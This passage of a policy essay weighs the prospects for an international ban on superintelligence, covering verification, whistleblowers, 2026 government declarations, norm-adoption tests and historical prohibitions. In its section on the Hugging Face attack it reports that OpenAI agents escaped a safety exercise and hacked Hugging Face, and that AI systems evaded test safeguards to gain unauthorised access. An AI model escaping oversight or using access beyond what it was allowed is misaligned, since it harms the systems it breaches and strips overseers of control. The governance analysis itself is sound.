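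Opponents of a ban have good reason to worry that this monitoring would make a country less free. Governments would track chips, read companies' code and question scientists about their work. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that letting a handful of people control superintelligence would be far worse for freedom. That answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would see a sure loss of liberty in exchange for protection from something that may never happen.

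### Whistleblowers

People inside a secret project can reveal what satellites and inspectors miss. The draft would forbid governments and companies from punishing these whistleblowers, void any contract that required their silence, and offer asylum to them and their families. Nuclear inspectors already use tips from whistleblowers, but the nuclear treaties do not protect them from their own governments.

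The threat of exposure would probably work well against companies. A secret training project would need hundreds of engineers, some of whom may already fear superintelligence, and many of whom could easily find another job. The threat is less reliable against a police state. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of employees, yet it had been running for about fifteen years when Pasechnik defected. Soviet scientists knew what would happen to their families if they talked. A small team working on algorithms would have even fewer people who might talk, and a fifteen-year delay in detection would be far too long.

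### After inspectors find a violation

Finding a violation does not stop it. In 1992 nuclear inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. The next year they asked to see two more sites, but North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments had thirteen years to respond but failed to prevent North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006.

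Governments would have much less time to respond to a violation involving AI. Suppose a country expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. At the speeds in the MIRI draft, it could complete 10²⁷ operations in about four months. If better methods had cut the requirement to 10²⁶, it could finish in under two weeks. Other governments would have to agree on what had happened and act within that time, and the country might have nuclear weapons.

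A switch that let other members disable the chips from abroad would help, but the necessary hardware is not ready, and no great power would readily give a rival that much control over its economy. Governments could also destroy the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need ten years or more to build superintelligence, but they decided against destruction because people would lose the AI services they already use. They think good monitoring would be enough if governments were determined to act on it.

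## How much support a ban on superintelligence has among states

Governments have signed several declarations about advanced AI since 2023, but none of the main ones calls for a ban on superintelligence. Most governments that have taken a position accept that people should stay in control of AI. Fewer have asked companies to test their most capable models before release and let outsiders check the results. A ban would go much further, because it would require companies not to build some systems at all. Many presidents and prime ministers have expressed concern about AI, but they have not agreed to any prohibition.

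### The Call for Control

In the second week of September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, publicly warned about how fast AI was developing. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the situation to the arms industry, saying in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that the government would have stepped in if three heads of military companies had announced that they were losing control of their products.

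On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. In the text released by the President of the Republic of Finland, they declared that AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control" and made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
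2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region to evaluate AI.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The last request comes closest to a ban, since governments that met after AI crossed a threshold might then decide to stop development. But the leaders did not propose any thresholds or commit to any action at such a meeting. They also addressed the request for mandatory testing to companies and did not promise laws to enforce it. Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor quoted in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), said the Call had no real power.

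Goodwin is right about its legal force, though weak declarations sometimes lead to stronger ones. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman points out that governments deliberately began the modern human rights system with commitments that required little, so that many states could accept them. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), however, he doubts that governments are willing to do much about AI together.

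Support for the Call grew quickly at first, reaching 26 countries by 25 September (Perspektif, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*, 2026), but only about 30 by 2 November (Teraz.sk, *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI*, 2026). The United States and China were absent from the start. So were Britain, France, Japan and India, as Stanciuc noted the day after the launch.

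### Paris and Manchester

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced a second declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Only six countries signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had been among the first to sign the September Call, so the Paris Call did little to widen support among governments.

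It did bring in ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the findings that are not sensitive, and comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

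The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but accepted no shared limits on risk. Each company can therefore still decide how much risk to accept. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

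Britain wants a larger agreement when it leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four aims of the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November. Under the compact, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check their work. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

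Burnham said that AI systems able to build themselves would bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point", but he did not propose to ban recursive self-improvement. His principle that humans must always retain control could still imply a ban on superintelligence if nobody knows how to control one. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also says there is no reliable proof that these methods will work on more powerful systems.

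A company could accept the same principle and say that its own methods will be good enough. The disagreement would then be about who has to prove what, and when. A ban would require developers to prove that they could control a superintelligence before building one. Under the September Call, they would test a model after building it but before releasing it.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain's effort needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which gives that forum an advantage over the September and Paris declarations. But the G20 works by consensus, so either government could insist on weaker wording, as Russia and the United States did in the talks on autonomous weapons.

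### China's position

China's government has officially supported human control of AI for several years. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it urged developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and favoured testing AI according to its level of risk. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping and then US President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

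The Chinese government could therefore accept much of the September Call, including its concern that poorer countries should share in the benefits of AI. China's absence may be partly due to who organised the Call. But the 2023 initiative also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, a complaint aimed mainly at American restrictions on chips. Chinese officials could also see a ban on superintelligence as obstruction if American companies were ahead when it took effect.

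None of these statements commits China to forgo any AI system, and Chinese leaders could cite them to justify either supporting a ban or building a superintelligence they claimed to control.

### The countries that endorsed "Super Intelligence"

On 4 October the White House announced that the United States and 16 other countries had endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. The countries promised to give researchers better access to what the declaration calls "Super Intelligence", along with data, computing power and laboratories. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the initiative and predicted that the technology would be "the greatest force in history for democratising research".

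IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that ministers said the technology was already speeding up research. They must have meant today's AI, as the American announcement on chips did, so a government could keep every promise it made in Kyoto and still support a ban on superintelligence.

Several governments have supported both efforts. Germany, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates endorsed the Kyoto Vision two weeks after signing the September Call, and Britain endorsed the Vision two months before Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact. They evidently want AI that is both useful and under control, as most governments probably do.

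The Kyoto Vision could still make a ban harder to achieve. A minister who has promised scientists more "Super Intelligence" will find it awkward to explain a ban on superintelligence. The White House also wants AI to run experiments autonomously and at scale. If those experiments include AI research, they could amount to recursive self-improvement.

### Applying the two tipping-point tests

The 2026 declarations follow a series of AI summits. Computer Weekly reports that all 28 governments at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They included China and the United States. Six months later, ministers meeting in Seoul agreed that AI could pose "severe risks", for example by helping terrorists make biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among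 the signatories. The February 2025 summit in Paris produced a broader text about open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain did not join it, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025).

| Declaration | Countries | United States | China | What the signatories supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Cooperation on identifying risks |
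| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Agreement that some risks could be severe |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | Open, inclusive and ethical AI |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20, later about 30 | No | No | Human control, testing, a possible institution |
| Kyoto Vision, October 2026 | 17 | Yes | No | Use of AI in science |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 | No | No | Common evaluation and accountability |

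Finnemore and Sikkink's first test for a tipping point is whether about a third of states have adopted a norm, which would be about 64 of the United Nations' 193 members. About 30 governments support mandatory testing of AI, a little under half the number needed. The norm that humans should keep control of AI may already pass the test, because governments that never signed the September Call also say they believe in it, and none openly argues for AI that nobody can control.

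No national government appears to have endorsed a ban on superintelligence. In September 2025, campaigners at the UN urged governments to agree by 2026 on binding "red lines" that AI must never cross. Armangau (2025) names Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, among the signatories, but neither could commit a government. As of December 2026, states have not agreed on any red lines.

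The second test is whether the critical states have adopted the norm. For a ban on superintelligence, these are the states able to build frontier AI, above all the United States and China. Britain and France also have strong developers, although the American company Alphabet owns Britain's Google DeepMind. None of the four governments supports a ban.

This second test matters much more here, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. New signatures from other countries are weak evidence of what those two governments will do. Chesterman observes that in the talks on autonomous weapons, states more able to use the weapons were generally less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The number of supporters would matter more once the United States and China had agreed, because they would need other countries to refuse to host developers who wanted to move.

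A prohibition norm against superintelligence is still in the emergence stage. Campaigners have begun to present building it as wrong, but governments are not yet ashamed to be associated with it. The United States, which felt obliged to explain why it kept landmines in Korea, now uses "Super Intelligence" as a selling point.

The norm of human control has spread much further than support for a ban, partly because accepting it has not required governments to give anything up. Interest in AI safety has also fallen before. Chesterman recalls that within two years of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes, and the Paris summit was closer to a trade show.

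### How long earlier prohibitions took

Campaigners would need to move from this early stage to an effective ban before anyone built superintelligence. Earlier prohibitions mostly took decades.

| Practice | Starting point | First major restriction | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slave trade | 1787, London committee founded | 1807, Britain bans its own trade (20 years) | 1867, Cuba bans slave imports (80 years) |
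| Ozone-depleting CFCs | 1974, chemists' warning | 1987, Montreal Protocol (13 years) | 1996, deadline for ending nearly all production in industrial countries (22 years) |
| Chemical weapons | 1899, Hague ban on gas shells | 1925, Geneva Protocol bans use in war (26 years) | 1993, treaty bans possession (94 years) |

The starting dates of these campaigns are partly a matter of choice, and they greatly affect the projections. If a campaign against superintelligence began with the Statement of October 2025 and moved as fast as the one on CFCs, it would produce a treaty in 2038. At the pace of British abolition, it would produce a ban in one country in 2045. If the campaign is instead dated from 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to wide attention, those dates become 2027 and 2034.

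AI developers expect to need less time than that. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but warned that it might fail. Such a system could carry out the recursive self-improvement that some campaigners want to ban first, even if it were not superintelligent. After speaking to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in November 2026, Burnham said that AI development might soon involve little or no human work.

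Researchers outside the leading companies have usually expected slower progress. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 50 per cent date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Researchers would probably choose earlier dates now, given how much AI has improved since.

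If the 2047 estimate is right, campaigners have about as long as Clarkson and Wilberforce needed to win in Parliament, but far less time than Britain needed to suppress other countries' slave trade. If OpenAI meets its target, campaigners have about 15 months to stop AI systems from taking over AI research, which is much less time than any prohibition in the table took to take hold.

Some treaties have been quicker. Landmine campaigners won a ban in only five years, but the great powers did not join it. Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, and the great powers signed one in 1972. The Americans and British believed that the great powers had little use for these weapons, and the treaty did not provide for inspections.

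An agreement between the United States and China alone might also be quicker, since neither would have to wait for a worldwide movement. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on limiting strategic weapons in November 1969 and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. If formal negotiations between the United States and China began in January 2027 and took as long, they would finish in mid-2029. But AI changes much faster than missiles did, and both governments would first have to want a ban.

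### The attack on Hugging Face

A sudden shock might shorten the process. A small test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Governments discussed the attack at the UN General Assembly in September, and Aguirre describes the first three days. On Monday a UN-backed scientific panel cited the hack as it warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling", and Støre and Stubb published their Call. On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

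The September Call mentions AI systems that had evaded safeguards during tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, so the attack influenced its signatories. Støre was also reacting to warnings from researchers. Even after AI agents had escaped from a test, the leaders asked mainly for better testing and reporting.

The British government reacted similarly to a cyberattack on its Department for Work and Pensions in late November. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the hackers had used AI. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, and ministers will consider whether a new law on cyber security should also cover government services. These are sensible measures against hacking, but they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

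The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 had a comparable effect. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. The early warning convention directly addressed the Soviet government's initial concealment of the accident. Most countries with nuclear power kept using it.

### Whether change requires a crisis

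Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons owed much to gas attacks in the trenches. Chesterman accepts that states can sometimes act quickly, as they did over the ozone layer. But even in that case, the discovery of the ozone hole alarmed governments two years before they signed the Montreal Protocol.

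Crises often come before new institutions, but we can't estimate from these examples how often a crisis leads to one, because the list omits crises after which governments did little. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet members of the World Health Organization took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. They postponed the difficult question of how to share dangerous viruses and the vaccines against them, and the United States took no part.

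Some of Chesterman's own examples also began with a race. Germany released chlorine gas in April 1915 and Britain used gas five months later, but governments did not agree on the Geneva Protocol until 1925. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. An American plan for international control of atomic energy failed at the UN, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not open until 1957, and it was created partly to promote civilian nuclear power.

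A shock can encourage a race because it may reveal how powerful a technology is as well as how dangerous. In the invented example used earlier to explain assurance games, a state that saw a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would hold back if its rival did, because an expected loss of 20 outweighed a gain of 10. Suppose an AI system then disabled a country's power grid, and the attack convinced leaders elsewhere that having the best AI was worth 30. They would race unless the attack also raised their estimate of the risk above 30 per cent.

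After an AI disaster, state support for a ban may depend as much on who is blamed as on how many people are hurt. If an American company lost control of its system and the damage spread to several countries, governments would have a common reason to restrict such systems. If Americans believed that China had launched an AI attack on purpose, they would probably demand better AI of their own. Investigators might need weeks to find out which had happened, and leaders could commit to a response before then.

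Campaigners have little control over any of this, but they can try to have an agreement ready. Governments signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. It set no limits on CFCs, but it gave negotiators a place to meet and a plan for adding rules. They used the convention to finish the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The institution that Støre, Stubb and the others want UN members to explore could do the same for AI if it existed before the next crisis. However, the United States has rejected international control of AI, whereas it helped negotiate the ozone convention.
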